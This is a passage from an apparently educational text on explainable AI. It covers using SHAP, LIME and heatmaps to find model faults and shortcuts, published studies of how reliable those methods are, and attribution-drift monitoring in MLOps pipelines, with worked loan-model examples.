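Hullman and colleagues offer a partial solution for cases where people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. The evaluator calculates the value of the evidence at every threshold, meaning every probability at which someone might switch from one action to the other, and reports the smallest result. This guards against exaggerated claims but can be far too strict. In the invented example, the smallest value is zero because the possible thresholds include 0.9, even if no doctor or patient would choose it. Limiting the calculation to thresholds the people involved would accept seems more sensible.

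Changing the scoring rule doesn't help if the task leaves out what matters. For a refused loan applicant, Hullman and colleagues describe the task as finding changes that would bring the model's output as close as possible to the desired one. By this measure, earning £15,000 more is as good as paying off a small card balance if both lead to approval. They mention an alternative in which the applicant sees several possible changes and decides whether any is worth the effort. Both versions are about recourse, so an explanation would get no credit for revealing an error in the applicant's file or unlawful discrimination.

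In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework, Jessica Hullman discusses a related objection with a reader. The reader imagines an AI adviser that tells a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. The prediction is accurate because the physics department mistreats women. Some students who heard this reason would enrol out of indignation and do worse on the adviser's measure of success. The reader thinks the adviser should tell them anyway, out of respect for them as people. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem is wrongly specified, but adds that this is not why most vague research on explanations is vague.

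The bank's choice of task matters most when it wants to use an explanation internally and claim that this fulfils its duty to applicants. Debugging does benefit applicants. If an engineer uses SHAP to discover that the model penalises people from one branch, and the bank fixes the problem, future applicants get fairer decisions. The tests that follow also help the bank justify using the model at all, which is part of what it owes the public.

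But the repair does nothing for the person refused a loan last month unless the bank also reviews its past decisions. It may not help with their next application either, if their real problem is a utilisation figure that belongs to someone else. An engineer looking for patterns across thousands of files could easily miss one wrong entry that the applicant would recognise immediately. Legal rights to an explanation also belong to the person concerned, so a bank can't meet them by explaining the model to its own staff.

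Someone who takes the practical stance could respond by measuring how well explanations help with the applicant's task. A bank could take test files with known errors, show volunteers different explanations of the resulting refusals, and count how many find the error. This would be much better evidence than asking whether the explanations seem clear, and it might show that a copy of the file helps more than any explainer. On the normative stance, the bank would still owe a true account to applicants who did not intend to challenge anything.

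## Finding faults in a model with explanations

When an engineer uses local explanations as debugging signals, a careful search for a fault has six steps:

1. Notice an attribution that looks wrong for the task.
2. State the suspected fault precisely enough that a test could refute it.
3. Change the suspected feature, leave the rest of the input alone, and run the model again.
4. Repeat this for many cases, and compare the effect with that of other changes.
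5. Repair the data or the model.
6. Test again, using cases that played no part in the repair.

Suppose the bank's engineer looks through the SHAP charts of 50 refused applicants. For six of them, all from the Northgate branch, branch is among the three features with the highest scores. The engineer might suspect that some people the model refused at Northgate would have got their loan at another branch with the same file. This suspicion is precise enough to test, unlike "The model is unfair to Northgate."

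The engineer takes 2,000 Northgate applications, changes only the branch, and runs them through the model again. Refusals fall from 700 to 520, so the branch determined the decision for at least 180 people. For comparison, the engineer takes 2,000 applications from other branches and switches each to a different branch, never Northgate. Only 12 decisions change.

Some of the altered applications may be unrealistic. If an application combines a branch in one city with a home address in another, the training data may have contained nothing like it, and the model's output may be erratic. Switching applicants only to branches near their homes would reduce this risk.

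The obvious repair is to delete the branch column and retrain the model, but this makes the original test useless, because changing a column that the model no longer uses can't affect its predictions. The new model may have learned the same pattern from postcodes. The engineer therefore has to check whether refusals at Northgate have fallen, repeat the experiment with postcodes, and measure accuracy on loans not used to develop either model.

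### What a weak signal is worth

An explanation doesn't have to be right most of the time to be worth reading. Suppose that 10% of a company's models have a serious fault, and that engineers who read the explanations see something suspicious in 60% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. For 1,000 models, this gives:

| | Suspicious explanations | Nothing suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
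| Faulty models | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound models | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The chance that a model with suspicious explanations is faulty is

P(fault | suspicious) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

A suspicious explanation is still probably a false alarm. But by testing the models with suspicious explanations first, the company finds one fault for every four models it tests, instead of one for every ten. When nothing looks suspicious, the chance of a fault falls only to 40/760, or about 5%. If the company tested only the suspicious models, it would release 40 faulty ones.

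The explanations help only because engineers see something suspicious in more of the faulty models (60%) than the sound ones (20%). If they saw something suspicious in 60% of both, the chance of a fault in a model they flagged would still be 10%, and choosing models to test at random would work just as well.

The engineers' prior beliefs also matter. Suppose a model has already performed badly at a new site, and they put the chance of a fault at 50%. A suspicious explanation then raises that estimate to 75%, while an unremarkable one lowers it to 33%, which is still far too high to stop looking.

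### Faults that explanations helped to find

In the best-known demonstration, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed its predictions for ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

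| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues knew the fault was real because they had planted it. They had also checked the classifier on 60 more photographs, and it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

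The experiment probably makes LIME look better than it would in ordinary use. Twelve students had already thought of the snow after seeing only the predictions. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the other students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. And the fault affected every photograph, which made it easy to notice.

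In another experiment from the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues repaired a classifier and retested it. The classifier, which sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", was 94.0% accurate on test posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. It had learned from details such as authors' names and message headers. The researchers showed LIME explanations to online workers with no machine-learning expertise, asked them which words the classifier should ignore, and retrained it without those words. They repeated the process twice with new workers.

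The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. Each series of repairs took just under 11 minutes of work in total. The improvement is better evidence of practical value than the husky experiment, because it was measured by the repaired model's accuracy on new material and not by anyone's opinion of the explanations. Workers also improved the classifier more when a program picked a varied set of posts for them than when they saw a random set.

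Researchers have also found faults that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a neural network with a classifier that uses an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both did well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

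The neural network's heatmap for a photograph of a horse highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the problem did not show up in the test results, which were good.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing the photographs. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier became much less likely to answer "horse", while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

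The neural network had a different fault, which the team had missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 types of object. They found it with a program that sorts a model's heatmaps into groups with similar patterns. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the borders of the picture, where software had added padding to make the picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspects, though finding this one required many explanations and a program to sort them.

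### What confirmed the faults in X-ray models

In medicine, explanations have often contributed less to finding faults than popular accounts suggest. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, was 0.931 for new patients from the same two systems but 0.815 for patients in Indiana.

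At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have given an AUC of 0.861. A network could therefore do well by detecting which hospital system each X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues found that a separate network identified the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources.

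Heatmaps for that separate network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

The stronger evidence came from an experiment with the training data. Zech and colleagues put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and varied how common pneumonia was in each half:

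| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better on data from the hospitals it was trained on but worse on data from other hospitals. A heatmap could not have shown this pattern as clearly.

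Explanations contributed more to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, with positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and negative ones from a single American hospital. On X-rays from a Spanish region, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Neither simpler models nor a stricter definition of a positive case eliminated this drop.

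They then looked for the cause with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, patients' shoulders, and the markers that distinguish left from right. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative collections.

To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative picture and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They compared this with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, using the formula

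p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than swapping the markers. For the positive picture, p was 0.001, which means that no random swap had a larger effect. For the negative picture it was 0.005, so four did. The comparison matters because pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network. It shows that markers can swing a prediction, but since these figures come from one pair of pictures, they don't show how much of the networks' accuracy depended on markers.

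An external test can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a model that relies on it will keep its accuracy in the external test. Explanations and external tests can therefore catch different faults.

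*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcuts also affect models for other diseases, and that adding more training data doesn't necessarily help.

### Tests with planted faults

Success stories don't show how often explanations miss a fault or raise a false alarm. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image models and checked whether attribution methods revealed them. They measured the similarity of heatmaps with an index that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones.

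| Fault | How they created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | Emphasis on the background |
| Wrong labels | Wrong labels on 10% of the training pictures | Little difference from a model with correct labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost training | Random values in place of learned weights, starting from the last layer | Little change for several methods |
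| Wrong kind of input | Pictures of clothing, given to models for digits, animals or everyday objects | Often a normal-looking heatmap |

The only fault the heatmaps clearly revealed was the model's reliance on a spurious background. Adebayo and colleagues knew that the model used the background because the model was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. Heatmaps from 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to an ideal map of the background that took account of how the model responded to the background alone. Against a simpler ideal that marked the whole background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

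Guided Backpropagation and several similar methods, which alter the usual calculation of gradients, produced nearly the same heatmap after the network's later layers had lost everything they had learned. Because these heatmaps barely depend on the later layers, they can't reveal faults there.

For the wrong kind of input, heatmaps that looked alike could rank the pixels in almost unrelated orders, so comparing them by eye could give false reassurance. On clothing pictures, for example, the plain gradients of a clothing model and a digit model had a similarity of 0.70 but a rank correlation of only 0.001.

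Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that identifies dog breeds. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model | Spurious background | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
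| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They also relied on predictions to judge the models with lost training and unfamiliar breeds. This was sensible, but it might not have been possible with images they couldn't judge for themselves, such as X-rays. The spurious background is a fairer test of explanations because the predictions reveal less about the fault. Gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps seem to have helped there, but some participants still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the median recommendation was the same as for the sound model.

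Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that explanations are more useful when a model makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons than when it has lost its training. A model that has lost its training makes wrong predictions, so anyone who measures its accuracy will notice the fault without an explanation.

Idahl and colleagues also criticise experiments that show people only cases containing the fault. To illustrate the problem, they removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a training set. A model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review, and its accuracy on test sentences containing the word fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of sentences contained the word, so an engineer who reads explanations for 20 random sentences has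 less than an even chance of seeing the fault, and needs to read about 90 for a 95% chance. The engineer also has to notice that "movie" is an odd word to highlight.

Reading more explanations at random is a slow way to find a rare fault, so it helps to group similar ones, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, or to choose a varied set.

### Faults that nobody suspected

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the engineer doesn't know. Their example is someone who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that the model relies on a hospital tag.

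They worked with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and used three spurious signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a slight blur in the background. To make a model depend on a signal, they added the signal to every training picture in one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. They then added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes, and measured what share the model moved to the class associated with the signal. They considered the model faulty if the share was above 85%, and sound if it was below 10% for all three signals.

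The results for the hand X-rays depend heavily on the signal. The scores below measure how closely each heatmap resembles one that highlights only the signal. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Faulty model, tag | Sound model, tag | Faulty model, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
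| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag for the faulty model and, to a lesser extent, for a model that ignored it. An engineer who saw the highlighted tag could easily conclude that a sound model was faulty. This narrows the gap between true and false alarms, which makes the heatmaps less useful as a signal. (The results are similarity scores, so they can't replace the 60% and 20% in the earlier example.) For the blur, the heatmaps gave hardly any sign of the fault, even to researchers who knew it was there, so finding nothing suspicious is poor evidence that a model is sound.

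Adebayo and colleagues imitated an engineer who doesn't know about the tag by comparing the faulty and sound models' heatmaps for X-rays without it. They conclude that these heatmaps wouldn't alert anyone to the fault. Their numbers are less clear. For three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, so they did look different. But an engineer normally has just one model, and wouldn't know what a sound model's heatmap should look like.

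They also ran a study with 200 people, of whom about half had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others didn't. Each saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. One was SmoothGrad. Another, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The remaining kind shows the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model:

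| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that current methods are unreliable for practitioners, especially those who haven't been told what to look for.

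The ratings are also consistent with a milder conclusion, that explanations provide a weak debugging signal. SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the faulty model one point below the sound one whether or not they had received a warning, while people without explanations did not rate it lower. However, medians are a crude measure, and only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so the study provides little evidence about experienced engineers.

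The better argument for suspecting a fault beforehand comes from how the methods work. A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag only if the picture has one. TCAV tests only the concepts the user thinks of. A list of influential training examples reveals the tag only if the engineer starts from a picture with a tag and notices that the examples share it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to choose inputs that contain the suspected signal and to explain the prediction for the class associated with that signal.

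But an engineer who already suspects the tag can more simply add it to some pictures and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their models were faulty. Explanations are therefore most reliable for confirming a suspicion that an engineer could test without them.

Explanations can still prompt a suspicion, as the source tag and the aeroplane padding show. This is most likely when the signal is visible, occupies a definite part of the input, and appears in many of the cases the engineer looks at. A tag on a fifth of the horse photographs meets all three conditions. For signals that don't, such as a faint blur, an engineer would do better to list plausible shortcuts and test each directly.

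### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also trust explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used two tools to uncover common problems in building and evaluating models. One was SHAP, and the other was a program for building additive models that people can read directly. They observed 11 data scientists at work, surveyed 197, and concluded that data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Since one of the tools produces readable models, replacing a black box with a readable model wouldn't necessarily prevent over-trust.

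In the earlier example of 1,000 models, engineers who treated every suspicious explanation as proof of a fault would try to repair 180 sound models as well as the 60 faulty ones. Testing these models directly before repairing any would prevent this.

A direct test can still leave open what kind of problem the engineer has found. The experiment with the Northgate applications established that the model uses the branch. It didn't establish why, or whether the model is wrong to do so. For that, the engineer has to look at the bank's records, which might show any of these:

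| What the records show | Where the problem lies | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate staff entered many incomes in the wrong currency | The data | Correct the records and retrain |
| Northgate customers repaid as reliably as similar customers elsewhere | The model | Change how the bank trains it |
| Northgate customers really did default more after a local factory closed | Possibly neither | Decide whether the pattern will last and whether the bank may use it |

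In the last case, the explanation points to a true fact about past customers, but that fact could be a bad basis for future decisions, for example if a new employer has moved in. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a neural network that learned to play a pinball video game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because it had learned to score endlessly by nudging the table. That strategy works well in the video game, but a real table would register a tilt and end the turn.

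A shortcut in the data doesn't always become a fault in the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues' two classifiers used the same collection of photographs, which included source tags, but only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tags to recognise horses. Researchers can look for shortcuts in a dataset before training the final model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each check for a particular shortcut in X-ray collections. If such a "detective" can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, other models could learn the same shortcut. The detectives could identify the diagnosis from sharpness and contrast in one public collection, COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

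Business researchers often make the opposite mistake and treat an explanation of a model as a discovery about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them to explain a model. In 42% of these, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. One paper, for instance, used SHAP to say what makes hotel guests satisfied and how managers should plan their services.

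Such a conclusion requires the model to describe the data correctly and the explanation to describe the model correctly. Even that may not be enough, because the sign of a SHAP score doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. In the linear model from earlier, more income raises the output, but an applicant who earns £30,000 scores −5 for income because the average is £40,000.

Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on artificial data in which they knew the true effect of every feature and all the effects were linear. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, often getting wrong even whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome, and they did worse as the number of features grew. This was so even when the models predicted well and the features were independent.

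Dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average helps. In the income example, −5 divided by −10 gives the correct half point per £1,000. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. None of these adjustments removed the problem completely, so Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations only to propose hypotheses about the data, which researchers should then test by other means. For the bank, that would mean using the loan records, without an explainer, to compare the default rate of Northgate customers with that of similar customers at other branches.

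## Explanations among the other checks in an MLOps pipeline

The search for the Northgate fault started because an engineer happened to read 50 SHAP charts. A bank needs something more regular than that, so it runs a fixed series of checks before it releases a model, and repeats some of them for as long as the model is in use. Suppose the bank is building a new credit model from 100,000 past loans, to predict whether a borrower will default within a year. These are the main checks:

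| Stage | Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Types, ranges, missing values | Did the bank collect and convert the data correctly? |
| Training | Accuracy on held-out loans | Does the model predict well for borrowers like those it learned from? |
| Release | Results by subgroup | Does it do much worse for some groups? |
| Release | Calibration | Do about 10% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default? |
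| Release | Perturbation tests | Do decisions change when a feature that shouldn't matter changes? |
| Release | External validation | Does the model work in another region or a later year? |
| Monitoring | Drift in inputs | Do current applicants differ from past ones? |
| Monitoring | Drift in attributions | Do different features now drive the model's outputs? |
| Monitoring | Delayed outcomes | Did the borrowers repay? |

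SHAP and LIME use the model and its inputs, but not the record of who repaid, so they aren't enough to answer any question in the table that depends on whether the predictions were right. They can help explain a bad result from one of the other checks, or suggest a check that nobody had planned.

### From the data to the release tests

Some of the worst faults are simple. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, give the example of a lender whose model used applicants' ages. When the lender made the age question optional, a check for missing values caught the change. Switches from feet to inches or from kilograms to grams are also common. The model keeps producing answers after such changes, so they can easily go unnoticed. The bank should keep running its data checks after release, because the steps that convert and combine the data keep running too.

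Attributions add little at this stage. If incomes arrive in pence instead of pounds, a check on the range of values will reveal the problem sooner and less ambiguously than a SHAP chart.

Explanations are more useful during training. The bank holds back 20,000 loans to measure accuracy, but these come from the same records as the rest and can share their faults. Suppose one column counts the reminder letters sent to each borrower. The bank sends reminders only after a missed payment, so the column predicts default very well in both the training and the held-out loans, but it is always zero for a new applicant. An engineer who sees this column at the top of the SHAP charts should recognise the problem immediately, and can confirm it by removing the column and measuring accuracy again.

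Calibration matters because the bank uses the predicted risks to set its cut-off. If a model halves everyone's risk, it still ranks borrowers in the right order, but twice as many will default as the bank expects. A SHAP chart would not reveal this error, because it divides up the predicted risk whether or not that risk is correct. For external validation, which Ghassemi and colleagues recommend in medicine, the bank could use loans from a region left out of training.

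Attributions can reveal differences between subgroups that approval rates miss. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, trains a second model to predict which social group a person belongs to from the attributions for their prediction. If it does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even if it approves them at the same rate. For example, a lending model might refuse women mostly because of part-time work and men mostly because of missed payments. But groups whose finances differ will tend to have different attributions under any model, so this result is a reason to look further and doesn't prove discrimination.

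### Pipelines that can block a release

A bank can program its pipeline to reject any model that fails a test. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built one for models that predict heart disease. It blocks a release if either of two differences between men and women is above 0.05:

- The demographic parity difference is the gap between the share of men and the share of women for whom the model predicts disease.
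- The equalised odds difference is the larger of two gaps, one in the share of sick patients the model detects and the other in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags.

| Model, trained on data from 303 patients | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalised odds difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 0.31 | 0.00 | Blocked |
| After giving some patients more weight in training | 86% | 0.04 | 0.03 | Released |

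The original model had the same error rates for men and women. It could still have predicted disease more often for one sex because the disease was more common in that sex among these patients. The pipeline therefore blocked a model with equal error rates and released one with slightly unequal ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the hospital means by fairness. A bank has to make the same choice between equal approval rates and equal error rates.

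The limit of 0.05 is also very tight for so few patients. The validation set was a fifth of the data, or about 61 people. Even if half of them were women, changing the prediction for one woman would move the women's rate by more than three percentage points, so changing the predictions for two women could determine whether the pipeline released the model.

Hossain and colleagues describe SHAP and LIME as release gates too, but set numerical limits only for fairness and drift. The pipeline saves a SHAP report with each version of the model. A model with an alarming report would pass unless somebody read it and objected. The saved reports are still useful because an engineer who investigates a later fault can see what the attributions were at release.

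A bank's pipeline could block any model whose explanations rank the applicant's branch among the top ten features, but it would be safer to test the model's decisions. Deleting the branch from the inputs would satisfy the rule on explanations even if the model then relied on postcodes. The pipeline could instead change the branch or postcode on 2,000 applications and block the release if more than 1% of the decisions changed.

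The bigger risk is that people will take a stored explanation as proof that somebody validated the model. The heart disease pipeline stores its SHAP report alongside an "Assurance Pack", which contains a model card and other documents. For the largest dataset, of 70,000 patients, the report ranked systolic blood pressure first, which fits medical knowledge. Ten clinicians gave SHAP's overall charts an average of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. None of this measures whether patients would benefit.

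Hossain and colleagues did measure that separately, using a standard formula:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of sick patients the model flags, FP is the number of healthy patients it flags, N is the number of patients, and t is the risk above which doctors would treat someone. With t at 15%, the model's net benefit was 0.412, while treating everyone would have given 0.411. The difference is equivalent to treating one more sick patient per 1,000 without treating any more healthy ones. The model was hardly worth using at that threshold, and nobody could have learned this from the SHAP report.

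Numerical gates also need supervision. In one place, Hossain and colleagues report a demographic parity difference of 0.07 in production and call it compliant, although their own limit is 0.05.

### Watching the model before the outcomes arrive

Once the credit model is in use, the best check is to compare its predictions with what borrowers do. The bank stores each application's inputs and prediction under an identifier so that it can add the outcome later. But for this model, outcomes take a year to arrive, and the bank never gets them for applicants it refused. In the meantime, it has to look for signs of trouble in the inputs and outputs.

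A common test for drift in a numerical input is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. If 30% of past applicants earned less than £25,000 and 55% of this month's applicants do, the statistic is at least 0.25. Hossain and colleagues' pipeline retrains the model if the statistic exceeds 0.20.

With enough data, a statistical test will detect differences far too small to matter. Nigenda and colleagues therefore let users state how large a difference they will accept, and test whether the true difference is likely to be larger. A bank, for instance, might ignore any change of less than £1,000 in average income.

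Input monitoring also takes no account of the model, so it will flag a large change in a feature the model doesn't use and may miss a small change in one the model depends on.

### Attribution drift and Amazon's ranking score

Attribution drift occurs when the features that rank highest in a deployed model's attributions change over time. To measure it, the bank computes SHAP values for a large set of training cases and combines them into one score for each feature, usually the average size of its SHAP values. It does the same for recent applications and compares the two sets of scores.

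SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, compares the lists with a measure from search-engine research called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, gives the calculation:

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here a is a feature's score in the training data, fᵢ is the feature in position i in the training order, and f′ᵢ is the feature in position i in the live order. The divisor is 1 for the first position, about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third, so the top positions count most. If the order hasn't changed, the result is 1. SageMaker raises an alert if the result falls below 0.9.

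Suppose the credit model has three features, with training scores of 0.5 for utilisation, 0.3 for delinquency and 0.2 for inquiries. The best possible sum is

iDCG = 0.5/1 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.2/2 = 0.789

If the live order is inquiries, utilisation, delinquency, the sum becomes

DCG = 0.2/1 + 0.5/1.58 + 0.3/2 = 0.665

The score is 0.665/0.789, or about 0.84, so the bank gets an alert. These are the scores for every possible order:

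| Live order | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | 1 | No |
| Utilisation, inquiries, delinquency | 0.98 | No |
| Delinquency, utilisation, inquiries | 0.91 | No |
| Delinquency, inquiries, utilisation | 0.86 | Yes |
| Inquiries, utilisation, delinquency | 0.84 | Yes |
| Inquiries, delinquency, utilisation | 0.81 | Yes |

Amazon describes the score as running from 0 to 1, but in this example even a complete reversal gives 0.81. A score of 0.84 is therefore nearly the worst possible, though it may look like a mild change. In Amazon's own example, about college admissions, the training scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05, and a complete reversal gives 0.69. A threshold of 0.9 is thus stricter for some models than for others.

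The live attributions affect the score only through their order. Suppose a fault replaces every applicant's delinquency record with the same average value, and the feature's live attribution falls to zero. Delinquency drops from the middle of the list to the bottom, but the score is still 0.98 and triggers no alert, even though the model has lost its second most important feature. If utilisation's attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.31 but is still the highest, the score remains 1.

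According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the alert gives the combined score but doesn't name any features, so an engineer has to compare the two lists to find out which ones moved.

Google's Vertex AI monitors each feature separately. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* distinguishes skew, a difference between live and training attributions, from drift, a change in live attributions over time. Vertex AI compares each feature's average absolute attribution and raises an alert if the difference exceeds a threshold the customer sets. This would detect the lost delinquency records, because the feature's average would fall from 0.3 to zero. But it would miss a feature that used to raise most applicants' risk and now lowers it by the same amount, because taking absolute values removes the sign.

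Because SHAP scores can be added together, a bank can also monitor related features as a group. Google Cloud suggests combining a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose into a single loan attribution. This would avoid an alert when attribution only shifts from one of these features to another.

### A fault at Google

Google itself reported the best-known success of attribution monitoring. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an alert in October 2019 about a model that recommended content to billions of users. One feature had suddenly become much less important, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply at the same time. After an engineer retrained the model, two other features became more important and made up for the first, and accuracy recovered.

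The cause was a change in infrastructure. Another team produced F1, and after the change the feature was missing for many cases. Gruia's model still worked as designed, but on worse data.

This is good evidence that attribution monitoring can catch a serious fault in a real product. It is weaker evidence that the method is worth using, because Taly and Sato wrote the account for Google Cloud's blog in the month that Google began selling the feature. They don't say how many false alarms or missed faults there were. A check for missing values, which takes far less computing, might also have caught this fault, since F1 had lost much of its coverage. But attribution monitoring also shows that the missing feature mattered to the model, which would help a team with hundreds of features decide which alert to deal with first.

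### Changes that do no harm, and harm without a change

Taly and Sato acknowledge the method's limits and illustrate them with a small example that also works for loans. Suppose borrowers repay if exactly one of two conditions, a and b, is true. Everyone in the training data has b = 0, so a model that copies a is always right on that data. SHAP gives all the credit to a and none to b.

| Live applicants | Accuracy | Average size of a's attribution, baseline a = 0 |
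|---|---|---|
| As in training: b = 0, half have a = 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| All have b = 1, half have a = 1 | 0% | 0.5 |
| All have a = 1 and b = 0 | 100% | 1 |

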